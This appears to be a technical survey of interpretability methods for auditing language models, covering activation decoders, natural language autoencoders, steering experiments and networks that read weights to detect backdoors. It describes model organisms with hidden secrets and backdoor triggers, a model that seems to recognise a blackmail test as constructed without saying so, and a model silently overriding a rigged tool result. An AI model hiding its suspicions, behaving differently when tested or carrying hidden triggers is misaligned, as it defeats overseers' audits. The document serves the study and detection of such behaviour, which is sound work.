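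Researchers can also reuse a decoder by freezing the LoRA it learned with one subject and training only a new adapter for the next. Qwen3-4B scored 0.346 on Llama's activations this way. A smaller decoder is useful for large subjects, since reading a 12-billion-parameter model with a 4-billion-parameter decoder used less than half the GPU time per training pass.

*Universal Activation Verbalizer* includes a control in which the trained LoRA receives no activations. It did much better than the untrained decoder on classification questions, because it had learned what such answers usually look like. It was much weaker on facts and summaries, for which it needed the adapter. So the adapter carries information from the activation, but because every question was about the input text, the experiment can't show whether it carries anything the subject model added.

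Some pairs of models are much easier to connect than others. Kim, Mun and Han (2026), in *One Adapter Pair per Model*, used a separate adapter for each model to map its activations into a shared space. Before training, they fitted a linear map from each candidate model to a reference model and checked how often a converted activation was closest to the reference's activation for the same text, out of 4,096 possibilities. The models they kept passed at least 90% of the time, and the others at most 5%. A new compatible model needs only its own pair of adapters, trained on unlabelled text, to use tools built for other models, including an NLA.

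Adapters like these can also be used to describe SAE features. In *SAEVerbalizer*, Meng, Guo and colleagues (2026) trained three sizes of Google's Gemma 3 to describe their own features. With 12,000 training examples each, the models gave descriptions that agreed with reference labels for 15% (1 billion parameters), 35% (4 billion) and 49% (27 billion) of features at comparable depths. Meng and colleagues therefore trained linear adapters, which need no labels, to convert the two smaller models' features into a form the 27-billion-parameter model can describe.

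Most of these adapters are trained to convert the subject model's activation into the one that the interpreter's own model, or the model its tool was built for, computes on the same text. Where the two models represent a text differently, this training rewards the adapter for removing the difference, which may be exactly what an auditor is looking for. A linear map probably does limited harm, because it converts the direction for "France" in the same way whoever the text is about. A large adapter trained on answers about the text has more freedom to replace what the subject model represented with what a model would normally represent.

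### Answers the decoder already knew

Millicent Li and colleagues tested directly whether a decoder reports its own knowledge as if it were the subject's. They used the invented people in PersonaQA-Fantasy. The decoder had scored zero on these people when only the subject had learned the facts about them.

For the next test they used the larger version, with 200 people, and fine-tuned the decoder on the same biographies and interviews as the subject before training it to read activations. Its accuracy rose to between 0.15 and 0.33, depending on the attribute.

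Finally, they kept the knowledgeable decoder and replaced the subject with an ordinary Llama that had not been trained on any of these people. A faithful decoder should have scored 0, since the new subject had no such facts to read. It scored between 0.12 and 0.45.

| | Decoder not taught the facts | Decoder taught the facts |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Subject taught the facts | 0.00 | 0.24 on average |
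| Subject not taught the facts | Not tested | 0.27 on average |

The decoder did no worse when the subject model lacked the facts, so its success in the second test is no evidence that it read them from the subject. It may have used only the person's name from the activation, or nothing from it. With at most ten possible answers per attribute, a decoder that guessed from a learned list would be right about one time in ten, and more often if some answers were common. LatentQA training also does little to teach a decoder to report that the subject lacks a fact.

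This is the opposite of the hint experiment, where the copy benefited from answering from its own habits because the subject shared them. The strategy fails when the two models differ, and an auditor usually doesn't know where they differ.

### Blind spots for a persistent secret

Starting from a different model is one way to avoid inherited habits, but an interpreter can also pick up blind spots from the activations it trains on. *When Activation Oracles Learn Not to Read* builds Taboo versions of Qwen3-8B with five secret words (leaf, moon, wave, flag and book). It trains oracles on the activations of each version and one on those of the ordinary model. All the oracles start from ordinary Qwen3-8B and use the same training data, so they differ only in which model supplied the activations.

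The leaf oracle was the worst at reading the leaf model, though it might be expected to be the best. For models trained only on Taboo games, the ordinary oracle named the secret word 94% of the time, compared with 71% for oracles trained on a model with a different secret from the one being read and 35% for those trained on a model with the same secret. When the researchers made a model with two secrets, leaf and moon, the leaf oracles gave "leaf" a low probability and "moon" a much higher one, and the moon oracles did the reverse. All the oracles did worse on models that had also learned to refuse direct questions, and the differences between oracles were smaller.

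The oracle's activations still contained the secret word. A probe on those activations near the last layers could identify the word far more often than chance. Switching off the oracle's adapter in layers 18 to 23 raised the probability of the right word more than switching it off anywhere else. The oracle had therefore learned not to output the word.

The most likely reason is that the secret was present throughout the training activations but almost never helped to answer the training questions, so the oracle learned to ignore it. An auditor who trains an oracle on the suspect model's own activations could therefore cause it to miss a trait that affects everything the model does. The study covers only Taboo words and one base model, so it is unclear how general the effect is.

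NLA training creates a similar incentive. If fine-tuning adds the same vector to every activation, the reconstructor can learn to add that vector itself, and mentioning it in the description would then not improve the reconstruction.

### The audited model or its parent

An interpreter that starts from the parent model and trains on the parent's activations can't have learned a secret that fine-tuning added later. If it outputs the secret, the information must have come from the fine-tuned model's activations. This only works if the interpreter can decode activations from a model it never trained on. Fraser-Taliente and colleagues report good transfer between fine-tuned versions of a model, although they say they "did not study this carefully". They typically start their NLAs for Claude from early versions of the assistant, and find that the NLAs also seem to work on the pretrained model.

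*Selecting The Most Informative Tokens in Natural Language Autoencoders* (2026) tested this on twelve Taboo models, one for each combination of four base models and three secret words ("moon", "ship" and "snow"). It applied the base models' verbalizers unchanged, and the explanations contained the secret word at 14 to 27% of token positions.

This rules out recall of the secret, but the verbalizer might still have guessed the word from the model's hints. The safest positions to check are in the user's message and the surrounding template. That text is identical for the three models built on the same base, so a verbalizer that only recovers text could not tell them apart there.

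The NLA could still be relying on recall in the audit of the reward-pleasing Claude Haiku 3.5, because Fraser-Taliente and colleagues started it from the model organism itself, as they would when auditing a production model. They interpret the NLA's mentions of the Oxford paper as latent knowledge of the organism that NLA training drew out.

Only NLAs reading the earlier layer mentioned reward models, which does suggest that the activations mattered. If the later-layer NLAs also started from the organism, they had the same knowledge in their weights, so recall alone doesn't explain the difference.

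### Which control separates reading from recall

As the six fact questions showed, a text-only control can't settle whether an interpreter copied from the subject model gets its answer from the activation or from its own training. Running the interpreter without activations shows what it can answer from the question alone, but doesn't detect whether it recovers only a name from the activation and fills in the rest from its own training.

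The test with the ignorant Llama does detect this. It keeps the interpreter, the text and the question the same, but replaces the subject with a model that lacks the fact or has learned a different one. The interpreter's answer should change if it is reading the subject's activations, and stay the same if it is recalling the fact from its own training.

For a fine-tuned subject, the obvious substitute is its parent model. The organism's NLA could read activations from ordinary Haiku 3.5 on the same prompts, and any mention of the Oxford paper would then have to come from the verbalizer's own weights. The hint experiment could use a version of Qwen trained to resist hints. An interpreter that only simulates its own response would still predict that the subject follows them.

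Such a test must use facts that the text leaves open. *On the Monitorability of Natural Language Autoencoders* argues more generally that a monitor with access to activations can outperform a transcript-only monitor only on claims that the transcript doesn't settle.

Researchers can't always swap the subject model. If a model learned something in its original training, any copy of it has the same knowledge, and there may be no similar model without it. Researchers can then start the interpreter from an unrelated model and accept the problems of translating between the two models' activations, or change the activation and check whether the interpreter's answer changes to match.

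## Causal tests of what a decoder says

Suppose a prompt asks a language model a multiple-choice opinion question and says most people chose option C. The model chooses C, and a decoder describes its activation as "going along with the majority". That description combines three claims, and each needs its own evidence.

| Claim | Meaning in the example | Evidence needed |
| --- | --- | --- |
| The activation encodes the majority's choice | The vector contains the information that most people chose C | A probe or decoder recovers it from the activation |
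| The model uses the majority's choice | Later layers compute something different because of it | Changing it inside the activation, and nothing else, changes the model's answer probabilities |
| The majority's choice changed this answer | Without that sentence, the model would have chosen another option | Running the same question without the sentence gives a different answer |

If the sentence raises the probability of C from 60% to 90%, the model uses the majority's choice but would probably have chosen C anyway.

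### Information that a model encodes but does not use

A probe can recover information that the model never uses, some of which Barez and colleagues describe as "leftover" from earlier processing. *Attention Deficits in Language Models* (2026) reports that a probe on the last layer identified the correct answer to 74% of the questions the model had just answered wrongly, 37 times the rate expected by chance.

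A model can also use information that probes mostly miss. *Causality ≠ Decodability, and Vice Versa* (2025) studies image models that count objects. Probes could read the count from the final layer, but replacing those activations didn't change the model's answer. Replacing activations in the middle layers did change it, although probes recovered little about the count there. A decoder that finds nothing is therefore weak evidence that the model isn't using the information.

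In *Natural Language Autoencoders can verbalize influence but don't report whether it changed the outcome*, Sood tested two released NLAs on social pressure. Sood ran each question with and without a persuasive addition, and counted the model as swayed if its answer changed to the suggested option. Sood then used a simple classifier to predict details of each run from the words of the NLA explanation. On survey questions, it predicted which option the addition favoured with an AUC of 0.814 and the model's answer with an AUC of 0.992. It predicted whether the addition had swayed the model with an AUC of 0.601, no better than predicting from the answer alone.

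A linear probe on the same activations did better. When the addition cited a survey, the probe reached 0.859 and the explanations 0.577, though the gap was much smaller for other kinds of pressure. Sood concludes that the activations contained information the explanations left out. However, a swayed model always chooses the suggested option, so a probe could score well by detecting that the suggestion and the coming answer agree, without any information about what the model would otherwise have said. Sood tested the answer alone as a baseline, but not this agreement.

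For each NLA, Sood also took 200 explanations and added a sentence about whether the model had been swayed. A true sentence helped the reconstructor no more than a false one, so training probably doesn't reward the verbalizer for mentioning the connection.

### Editing an explanation and steering with the difference

Because an NLA can turn text back into a vector, researchers can test whether a model uses something by editing words. They take an explanation $z$, change the relevant words to get $z'$, and have the reconstructor $AR$ rebuild an activation from each. They then add the difference to the subject model's real activation $h$:

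$$\Delta = AR(z') - AR(z), \qquad h' = h + \alpha\,\|h\|\,\frac{\Delta}{\|\Delta\|}$$

The strength $\alpha$ sets the length of the added vector relative to the activation, so at $\alpha = 0.5$ the vector is half as long as the activation. If the model uses what the explanation describes, its behaviour should change in the direction of the edit.

For the carrot couplet, Fraser-Taliente and colleagues changed "rabbit" to "mouse", "habit" to "house" and "carrots" to "cheese", and steered Claude Opus 4.6 only at the line break. At steering strengths of 0.5 and above, the model stopped rhyming with "rabbit", and "mouse" and "house" became its most common endings. The edit worked only about half the time, partly because some lines became incoherent, such as one ending "that of a mouse in a house of a cat".

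Fraser-Taliente and colleagues also tried replacing the whole activation with the one rebuilt from the edited explanation. This had no effect on Opus 4.6, but it consistently made Claude Haiku 3.5 produce "mouse". For Haiku, they used an NLA for the layer where earlier research had located the rhyme planning. They suggest that in Opus the plan may matter more at a different layer, be spread over several tokens, or have been rebuilt imperfectly. If the plan is also stored elsewhere, Opus could still produce "rabbit" after the replacement, and the explanation would have described only one copy of the plan.

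Another weakness of the rhyme test is that a vector built from a text that repeatedly mentions mice might make any model more likely to write "mouse", even if it had not planned to write "rabbit". The toy experiment in which the system prompt rewarded even numbers avoids this problem. Without the reward, Opus 4.6 always gave an odd number, as the user had asked. When the reward was offered, the model never mentioned it.

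Fraser-Taliente and colleagues changed "reward" to "penalty" in explanations of the activation at the end of the system prompt's reward tag. They averaged the resulting vectors over five explanations, added the average at that one token, and repeated the procedure ten times. The model gave odd numbers more often than when they added a random vector, and it always answered with a number. The edit changed only how the explanation described the incentive, so the model must have switched to odd numbers in response to that meaning.

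However, the rate at which Opus gave even numbers was sensitive to small changes in the prompt and to numerical details of the computation, and the experiment did not appear to replicate on Anthropic's public API.

Šekrst and Geld also question what the result shows about the model's state. The added vector carries the content of the edit, so Opus may respond as it would if told in the prompt that even numbers are penalised. They accept that the state is causally connected to the choice of number. But the state could be a belief, a representation of the instructions or a tendency towards a certain output, and steering would affect each of these in the same way.

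### Better controls for edited explanations

A random vector is a weak control because it doesn't correspond to any text. *VERS* (Vitenko, 2026) compared edits with opposite meanings. Vitenko trained an NLA for the small reasoning model Qwen3-1.7B and applied it at paragraph breaks while the model worked through maths problems. Vitenko replaced the last paragraph of the explanation, which usually predicts what comes next, with a fixed text predicting either a moment of doubt or a continuation of the solution, then added the difference once, at a strength of 0.25.

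The table shows how often the next paragraph began with a word of doubt, such as "Wait" or "Hmm". Vitenko tested 200 breaks before ordinary paragraphs and 200 before paragraphs that had originally begun with "Wait".

| Added vector | Before an ordinary paragraph | Before a "Wait" paragraph |
| --- | --- | --- |
| None | 8.8% | 96.5% |
| Edit predicting doubt | 35.1% | 96.7% |
| Edit predicting continuation | 6.5% | 74.2% |
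| Random vector of the same length | 6.5% | 94.1% |

Each edit moved the model toward the edit's meaning. Vitenko kept the strength low because at higher strengths even the control edits suppressed doubt. This is a reason for caution about the rhyme test, where the added vector was at least half as long as the activation when "rabbit" disappeared.

Vitenko then averaged the continuation edits from 35 breaks in a single solution into one direction and added it repeatedly while the model solved new problems. On GSM8K, a set of school maths problems, this shortened the model's output by 45.8% and lowered accuracy by 0.82 percentage points. Adding random vectors did not shorten the output. So edited explanations can be useful for controlling a model.

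The steering results are a weaker test of whether the original explanation was true. Vitenko did not try texts written by hand without the verbalizer's explanation, and says the results don't show that the explanation was needed. One explanation in the paper quotes a sentence that the model never wrote. The edited version keeps that sentence, so its effect largely cancels when Vitenko subtracts one rebuilt vector from the other. The steering can therefore work even if much of the explanation is false.

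A check that doesn't depend on the reconstructor is more convincing. In one of Anthropic's audits, a calculation tool was rigged to return 492 when the right answer was 491. Opus 4.6 reported 491 without mentioning the conflict. The NLA explanations suggested the model had already worked out 491 and was relying on that answer. Fraser-Taliente and colleagues then used attribution graphs, which estimate how strongly SAE features affect a particular output. Features for numbers ending in 91 were active while the model read the original problem, and the model attended more strongly to its own answer than to the tool's result.

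### Evaluation awareness

Editing is less useful when researchers want to know whether a model suspects it is being tested. A model that recognises a test for dangerous behaviour may behave better than it would in real use. In one of Anthropic's tests, the model learns that an engineer plans to replace it and is having an affair. Opus 4.6 declined to blackmail him, and its written reasoning never mentioned a test, but NLA explanations included "this feels like a constructed scenario designed to manipulate me."

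Nobody can directly observe whether the model believed it was being tested, so Fraser-Taliente and colleagues changed things that should strengthen or weaken that belief and checked whether the explanations changed too. From each transcript, they took 50 random tokens of the model's response and generated an explanation for each token. A language-model grader counted the transcript as aware if at least one explanation indicated that the model thought it was being tested. Two of the researchers graded 186 explanations by hand and agreed with the grader on 97% of them.

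In the first experiment, Fraser-Taliente and colleagues compared 16 evaluations with ordinary use. The grader flagged 2 of 50 transcripts (4%) from Anthropic's internal use of its coding tool, and both were conversations about designing evaluations. The researchers treat this 4% rate as an approximate noise floor. The rate was above 5% on 10 of the 16 evaluations, and on seven of these the model never voiced suspicion. With only 50 transcripts, the true floor could plausibly be from under 1% to about 14%, so a rate just above 5% may be noise. The two false alarms also suggest that the measure can respond to the subject of the text.

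The second experiment steered the model with vectors computed from the difference between a prompt saying that the model was being tested and a matched prompt that did not. Adding these vectors raised the measured awareness on all six evaluations, and subtracting them lowered it. This shows that the NLA responds to a representation of being tested. But the steering covered every layer, including the one the NLA reads, so the verbalizer could have detected the added vector itself. The result is weaker evidence about whether the model has such a representation without steering.

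In the third experiment, Claude rewrote the user prompts of eleven evaluations to make them more realistic. For example, a four-option chemistry question became a message from someone who had just made a compound in the lab and wanted help identifying it. Measured awareness was the same or lower on all eleven, although several of the differences were within the noise.

Together, these results are decent evidence that the explanations track some state related to being tested, even when the model's output doesn't mention a test. As Šekrst and Geld objected, that state could represent how artificial the prompt sounds. The experiments also don't measure whether the state affected the model's behavior.

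Fraser-Taliente and colleagues recommend using the measure only to compare evaluations or conditions, because the percentages depend on an arbitrary rule. If each explanation independently had a 1% chance of being flagged, checking 50 tokens would flag about 39% of transcripts, and checking 10 would flag about 10%. Neither figure is the model's estimate of the probability that it is being tested. On the blackmail test, the model voiced suspicion more often than the explanations revealed it. Fifty tokens cover only a small part of a response several thousand tokens long, and even explanations of tokens next to the voiced suspicion did not mention it.

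A researcher could instead ask the model afterwards whether it thought it was being tested. Fraser-Taliente and colleagues prefer the NLA because the question might lead the model to conclude something new, and a deceptive model might lie. They speculate that a verbalizer has less room to draw its own conclusions because it receives only a single activation. That seems reasonable, but they did not compare the two methods in these experiments.

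### Predicting the effect of changing a prompt

A good explanation of behaviour should help someone predict what the model would do in a different situation. Researchers call this counterfactual simulatability. Karvonen, Ong and colleagues (2026), in *Would This Change Your Answer?*, built a large test of it. (Adam Karvonen also led the work on activation oracles.)

The CHIVE system generates many answers to real users' prompts and looks for unexpected behaviour. An agent then edits the prompt to find the cause. For example, Google's Gemma-3-27B was asked to explain a program containing a function `randomNum(max, min)`, and it misstated the range of the function's results in 26 of 30 answers. When the agent renamed the two parameters `a` and `b`, the error appeared in only 1 of 30 answers, so the misleading names had apparently caused it.

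Each test item describes a behaviour and an edit, with the claim that the edit would change how often the behaviour occurs by at least 30 percentage points. The claim counts as true if the measured change was at least 50 points and false if it was at most 15. The false items are plausible because the agent had considered those edits worth trying.

Claude Opus 4.8 read the transcript and estimated the probability that each assertion was true. In some conditions it could also make up to five calls to an activation oracle, an NLA or an SAE. It wasn't allowed to change the prompt or the activations, since that would come close to running the experiment it was supposed to predict. The researchers repeated the test with two other predictors. These are the AUCs for 1,294 items about Gemma:

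| Predictor | Transcript only | With activation oracle | With NLA | With SAE |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Opus 4.8 | 0.814 | 0.810 | 0.808 | 0.812 |
| GPT-5.5 | 0.819 | 0.810 | 0.812 | 0.809 |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 0.793 | 0.784 | 0.654 | 0.746 |

None of the tools beat reading the transcript. The same was true when the subject was Qwen3-8B. Karvonen and colleagues also varied the number of tool calls and had another model try to improve the prompts overnight, without success.

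The NLA mostly made Opus more likely to predict that an edit would have no effect. With the NLA, Opus's accuracy rose from 74% to 81% on items where the edit did not change the behaviour, but fell from 73% to 63% on items where it did. Overall accuracy went from roughly 73% to 72%.

NLA explanations can mislead. In one example, a user asked what goals streamers set on the video platform Twitch, and Gemma looked up a channel called "xqc". Gemma had copied the name from the default setting of a different tool, the only place it appeared in the prompt. The NLA explanations at that name were about famous streamers, which was plausible because xQc is one, so Opus wrongly concluded that changing the default would make no difference. The NLA helped in another case, where Gemma had recommended building a chatbot with a model that can't generate text. The explanations contained no sign of that limitation,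 and Opus correctly predicted that adding a reminder that the chatbot must reply in natural language would not change the recommendation.

NLA explanations usually mentioned both the relevant part of the prompt and the behaviour, but almost never linked them. Among 479 items where the edit changed the behaviour, the explanations Opus requested stated the causal link in only three (0.6%). Generating explanations for every token raised this to only 1.2%.

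Bazzani and Mossing found a similar limit when they tested whether NLAs could reveal that a misleading mark had caused a wrong answer. Neither better NLAs nor training beyond the first 100 steps improved the score. They suggest that activations may contain little information about what a model would do under different conditions. This is plausible because an activation comes from the computation that took place, not the one that would have produced the alternative answer. But Karvonen and colleagues also leave open the possibility that activations contain the information and current tools fail to extract it.

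Training the subject model to predict its own behaviour improved predictions more, relative to the starting point, than giving a separate predictor these tools. After training on CHIVE data, two Qwen models came within 0.03 AUC of Opus reading the transcript. This does not show that they had privileged information. When Karvonen and colleagues trained Qwen3-8B and Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct on data about themselves and about each other, each predicted the other's behaviour as well as the other model predicted its own. Belinda Li's group had found a clear advantage for self-prediction on hints, using nearly the same pair of models. Karvonen and colleagues suggest that the advantage may be fragile, or may appear on their more varied task only with more training data.

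### Matching activations and matching behaviour

An activation can be close to the right one and still produce the wrong behaviour. Im, Oldfield and colleagues (2026) tested this in *Interpreting Model Reasoning Through Behavioral Counterfactuals*, using a small network that edits the activations of a reasoning model. The model judged whether the writer of a personal story was in the wrong. In one version of the prompt, the user added, "I think the author is in the wrong but curious what you think." The editing network had to make the model respond to one version as if it had received the other.

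They trained one version of the network to match the activations from the other prompt. They trained another to match the probabilities the model would then assign to each next word. To compare them, they kept the written response fixed and measured how much of the difference in next-word probabilities the edits removed:

$$\text{recovery} = 1 - \frac{\text{remaining difference}}{\text{difference without edits}}$$

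On DeepSeek-R1-0528-Qwen3-8B, the network trained on next-word probabilities recovered 47.8%, while the one trained on activations recovered 20.4%, even though its activations were closer to the target. On Gemma-4-E4B-it, recovery with the network trained on activations could be negative, meaning that the edits moved the probabilities further from the target.

Because these editing networks are not NLAs, their results don't carry over directly. But they show why judging an NLA by reconstruction alone is risky. A small error in a direction the model depends on can change its behaviour more than a large error in a direction it doesn't use.

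### What the transcript hides

Karvonen and colleagues' test may leave out the cases where activations should help most. Every cause in CHIVE is something an agent can edit in the prompt, so a predictor reading the transcript always sees the cause. A hidden motive or unspoken suspicion may leave no trace in the text. The success of activation tools on model organisms fits this objection, because narrow fine-tuning often adds concepts to the activations that the prompt doesn't contain.

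Im and colleagues offer some support for it. The user's suggestion lowered DeepSeek's accuracy from 72.3% to 62.5%, but they found explicit acknowledgement of the suggestion in only 113 of 500 responses, and in 4 of 500 for Gemma. They then replaced activations from one version of the prompt with those from the other, at the question and at filler tokens such as line breaks. This recovered 19.3% of the effect on next-word probabilities for DeepSeek and 16.2% for Gemma, well above what they recovered by replacing activations at the same number of random tokens. Part of the suggestion's influence was therefore in places where a reader of the text would probably not look.

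This experiment changes activations, whereas CHIVE's predictors could only read them. It also requires running the model on both versions of the prompt, which already reveals whether the suggestion changed the answer. The experiment is good evidence about where the influence passes through the model, but it does not show that a decoder could detect the influence from a single run, which an auditor would need to do when no alternative prompt exists.

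Karvonen and colleagues accept that CHIVE is only a proxy for questions whose answers can't be checked, but they argue that failure on checkable questions is a bad sign for the others. That is a reasonable default, though the argument is weaker for causes that don't appear in the prompt.

Another defence of NLAs is that they are better at suggesting hypotheses than at confirming them. Karvonen and colleagues tested this by describing four behaviours from the original NLA work to older Claude models, without giving the cause. The models named the cause the NLA had pointed to within three guesses at least 60% of the time. For the Russian replies to English prompts, faulty training data was Opus 4.1's first guess in nine of ten attempts and Opus 4.5's in three of ten. The people writing the descriptions knew the answers, which may have made guessing easier. Even so, an auditor who can get good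 guesses from a chatbot mainly needs help deciding which one is right, and the activation tools did not provide that help on CHIVE.

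## Networks that read weights instead of activations

An activation decoder can describe only what an input triggers in the subject model. Goel and colleagues fine-tuned a version of Qwen3-8B to bring up the NBA when a message begins with "Your SEP code is 432", and to answer normally otherwise. An auditor could ask this model a thousand ordinary questions and collect activations with little or no sign of basketball, even though the model's weights encode the behavior the whole time.

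Weights are hard to read, partly because there are so many of them and partly because very different sets of weights can compute the same function.

### One function, many lists of weights

Take a small network with one input and two hidden units:

$$f(x) = 2\,\mathrm{relu}(x) + 3\,\mathrm{relu}(-x)$$

Here $\mathrm{relu}(z)$ is $z$ if $z$ is positive and 0 otherwise, so $f(4) = 8$ and $f(-4) = 12$. The first hidden unit multiplies the input by 1 and its own output by 2, and the second uses $-1$ and 3. With the input weights first, the network's weights form the list $(1, -1, 2, 3)$.

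Swapping the two hidden units gives the list $(-1, 1, 3, 2)$. Every number has moved, but the function is the same, because $3\,\mathrm{relu}(-x) + 2\,\mathrm{relu}(x)$ is the same sum in a different order. A layer of 10 hidden units has $10!$, or 3,628,800, such orderings, and a second layer of 10 raises the total to about 13 trillion. Training starts from random weights, so two networks that learn the same function will rarely have their units in the same order.

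Some reorderings change the function. Swapping only the input weights gives $(-1, 1, 2, 3)$, for which $f(4)$ is 12. *Neural Functional Transformers* (2023) calls such reorderings "false symmetries". For the function to stay the same, each hidden unit must keep its incoming and outgoing weights, so the rows of one weight matrix and the columns of the next must be reordered in the same way.

An interpreter can respect this symmetry by being invariant or equivariant. Write $U$ for a network's weights and $\sigma U$ for the same weights after a reordering of units that doesn't change what the network computes. A function $F$ is invariant if $F(\sigma U) = F(U)$ and equivariant if $F(\sigma U) = \sigma F(U)$. An interpreter that predicts a network's accuracy should be invariant, since reordering the units doesn't affect accuracy. One that edits weights should be equivariant, so that when two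 units swap places, their edits do too.

### Deriving an equivariant layer

Suppose $W$ is a 2 by 2 weight matrix between two hidden layers, so that its rows and its columns can each change order. A linear layer takes $W$ and outputs another 2 by 2 matrix. Each of the four outputs is a weighted sum of the four inputs, which makes 16 coefficients. The top-left output is

$$L(W)_{11} = p\,W_{11} + q\,W_{12} + r\,W_{21} + s\,W_{22}$$

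Equivariance then fixes the other three. Swapping the rows of $W$ must swap the rows of $L(W)$, so the bottom-left output has to use the same coefficients with the rows exchanged:

$$L(W)_{21} = p\,W_{21} + q\,W_{22} + r\,W_{11} + s\,W_{12}$$

Swapping the columns determines the two outputs on the right in the same way. Only four coefficients remain: $p$ for the entry itself, $q$ for the other entry in its row, $r$ for the other entry in its column, and $s$ for the diagonally opposite entry.

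The usual way to write this layer uses sums. Let $\mathbf{1}$ be a column of ones and $\top$ mean transpose. Then $\mathbf{1}\mathbf{1}^\top W$ replaces each entry with the sum of its column, $W\mathbf{1}\mathbf{1}^\top$ replaces it with the sum of its row, and $\mathbf{1}\mathbf{1}^\top W\mathbf{1}\mathbf{1}^\top$ replaces it with the sum of the whole matrix. The layer is

$$L(W) = aW + b\,\mathbf{1}\mathbf{1}^\top W + c\,W\mathbf{1}\mathbf{1}^\top + d\,\mathbf{1}\mathbf{1}^\top W\mathbf{1}\mathbf{1}^\top$$

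Comparing coefficients gives $d = s$, $c = q - s$, $b = r - s$ and $a = p - q - r + s$, so the two forms describe exactly the same layers. With $a = 1$, $b = 2$, $c = 3$ and $d = 1$, for example:

$$L\begin{pmatrix}1 & 2\\ 3 & 4\end{pmatrix} = \begin{pmatrix}28 & 33\\ 42 & 47\end{pmatrix}, \qquad L\begin{pmatrix}3 & 4\\ 1 & 2\end{pmatrix} = \begin{pmatrix}42 & 47\\ 28 & 33\end{pmatrix}$$

The top-left entry of the output is $1 + 2 \times 4 + 3 \times 3 + 10 = 28$, since the input's first column sums to 4, its first row to 3 and the whole matrix to 10. Swapping the input's rows swaps the output's rows.

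The argument also works for larger matrices. In *Deep Models of Interactions Across Sets*, Hartford, Graham and colleagues (2018) proved that, apart from an added constant, no more general linear layer is equivariant. They studied tables of film ratings, where the order of users and films is also arbitrary. For a 1,000 by 1,000 matrix, an unrestricted linear layer would need a trillion coefficients, while the equivariant layer still needs four.

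A network has several matrices, and the order of one matrix's rows is tied to the order of the next one's columns. The full layer therefore also uses sums from the neighbouring matrices to compute the output for each weight. In the small network above, this would let the output for a unit's outgoing weight depend on its incoming weight. The first and last matrices need more coefficients because input pixels and output classes have a fixed order. To build a deep interpreter, researchers stack these layers with a nonlinearity between them and, for a single prediction, add up the results at the end.

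Navon, Shamsian and colleagues (2023) proved in *Equivariant Architectures for Learning in Deep Weight Spaces* that, despite this restriction, a network of these layers can approximate the output that the network whose weights it reads would give on a given input. The proof does not guarantee that training will produce a network that does this.

### From predicting accuracy to finding backdoors

The first large experiment did not use equivariant layers. Unterthiner, Keysers and colleagues (2020), in *Predicting Neural Network Accuracy from Weights*, trained about 120,000 image classifiers with 4,970 weights each, split evenly among four image datasets, with randomly chosen learning rates and other settings. They fitted predictors of test accuracy to half of the classifiers and tested them on the rest. On CIFAR-10, a dataset of small photographs in ten classes, a predictor given every weight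 reached an $R^2$ of 0.970. One given only 56 numbers, the mean, variance and five percentiles of each layer's weights and of its biases, reached 0.984. These statistics are invariant to the order of the weights, which may partly explain the better result.

This score is less impressive than it looks. Many of the classifiers had learned almost nothing, the best was right only 56% of the time on CIFAR-10, and the training settings alone predicted accuracy with an $R^2$ of 0.934. Much of what the predictors detect is probably whether training went well. Still, predictors fitted on one image dataset ranked classifiers for another with a Kendall correlation of 0.60 to 0.80, where 0 is a random order and 1 a perfect one. On much larger networks, called ResNets, the correlation with test accuracy fell to between 0.28 and 0.59.

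Navon and colleagues tested their equivariant layers on a task that depends more on the details of the weights. Each input network stored one picture by outputting the brightness at any given pixel position. The interpreter received only the weights and had to identify the digit or item of clothing in the picture.

| Interpreter | Digits | Clothing |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Ordinary network on the flat list of weights | 17.6% | 19.9% |
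| The same, trained on random reorderings too | 29.3% | 22.8% |
| The same, after matching up the units of different networks | 59.0% | 47.8% |
| Equivariant network | 85.7% | 67.1% |

Guessing would score 10%. Showing an ordinary network many reorderings helped little, as one would expect with so many possible orderings.

Zhou, Yang and colleagues (2023), in *Permutation Equivariant Neural Functionals*, derived an equivalent layer and extended it to convolutional networks, the standard type for images. They tested it on Unterthiner and colleagues' classifiers against a predictor that used only summary statistics. Their Kendall correlation was 0.934 on CIFAR-10, compared with 0.915 for the statistics predictor, and 0.931 on photographs of house numbers, compared with 0.843. However, Unterthiner and colleagues had already reported 0.93 and 0.85 with their own statistics-based predictor, so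 the gain on CIFAR-10 may be close to zero, while the gain on house numbers looks real.

Navon and colleagues acknowledge that their layers fit only one network shape at a time. *Graph Metanetworks for Processing Diverse Neural Architectures* (2023) avoids this by turning the input network into a graph. In the usual construction, which *Hierarchical Graph Metanetworks* (2026) describes, each neuron becomes a vertex that holds its bias, and each weight becomes an edge. The interpreter repeatedly updates every vertex using its neighbours. The vertices have no order, so the graph doesn't record the order of the neurons. The same interpreter can also process graphs of different shapes.

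Transformers have more symmetries. Attention uses its query and key matrices only through their product, so multiplying one by an invertible matrix and the other by the matching inverse doesn't change the network's output. *Equivariant Neural Functional Networks for Transformers* (2024) designs layers that respect the symmetries of attention and introduces a dataset of more than 125,000 small transformers, trained to recognise digits or sort news by topic.

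Detecting backdoors is more useful to an auditor than predicting accuracy, because ordinary tests can usually measure accuracy but miss backdoors. Langosco, Alex and colleagues (2023), in *Detecting Backdoors with Meta-Models*, trained an interpreter on about 4,000 image classifiers, some of them backdoored. It detected backdoors with more than 99% accuracy when the triggers were of the same kind as in training, and had "some success" with other kinds. Bau Lab's *Exploring Automated Weight Space Interpretability* singles out their work for also generating programs in RASP, a small language for describing what a transformer computes.

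Simple methods are strong competitors to interpreter networks that read weights. *Solving Trojan Detection Competitions with Linear Weight Classification* (2024) applies linear classifiers to weights in public backdoor-detection contests, without knowledge of the trigger. Like Langosco and colleagues' interpreter, these classifiers learn from labelled examples of backdoored networks, but an auditor may have no examples of the attack they need to detect.

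### Making a fine-tuned model describe its own change

Fine-tuning offers an easier target, since the auditor can ask only about what changed. Goel and colleagues' Diff Interpretation Tuning trains one LoRA adapter $A$ on many altered versions of a model. For each version $M_i$, they fixed the answer $y_i$ first, such as "Harry Potter", then had another language model write conversations in which a fan of that topic would speak, and fine-tuned on these. The adapter minimises the average of

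$$-\log P_{M_i \oplus A}(y_i \mid q)$$

where $M_i \oplus A$ is the altered model with the adapter added, and $q$ is always the same question, "What topic were you trained on?"

As in the tests on secret words, the prompt does not reveal the answer. On hidden topics, the adapted Qwen3-4B averaged 4.76 out of 5. Asking the altered model directly scored 1.21, and having another language model guess from the altered model's answers to 20 questions scored 1.38. The 20-question method did about as well as the adapter when each question began with the secret trigger, which a real auditor would not know.

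In a second experiment, Goel and colleagues made 8,860 versions, each trained on 100 invented news stories that expanded on one headline but never stated it. The adapter scored 4.22 at producing the headlines for 100 versions it had not trained on.

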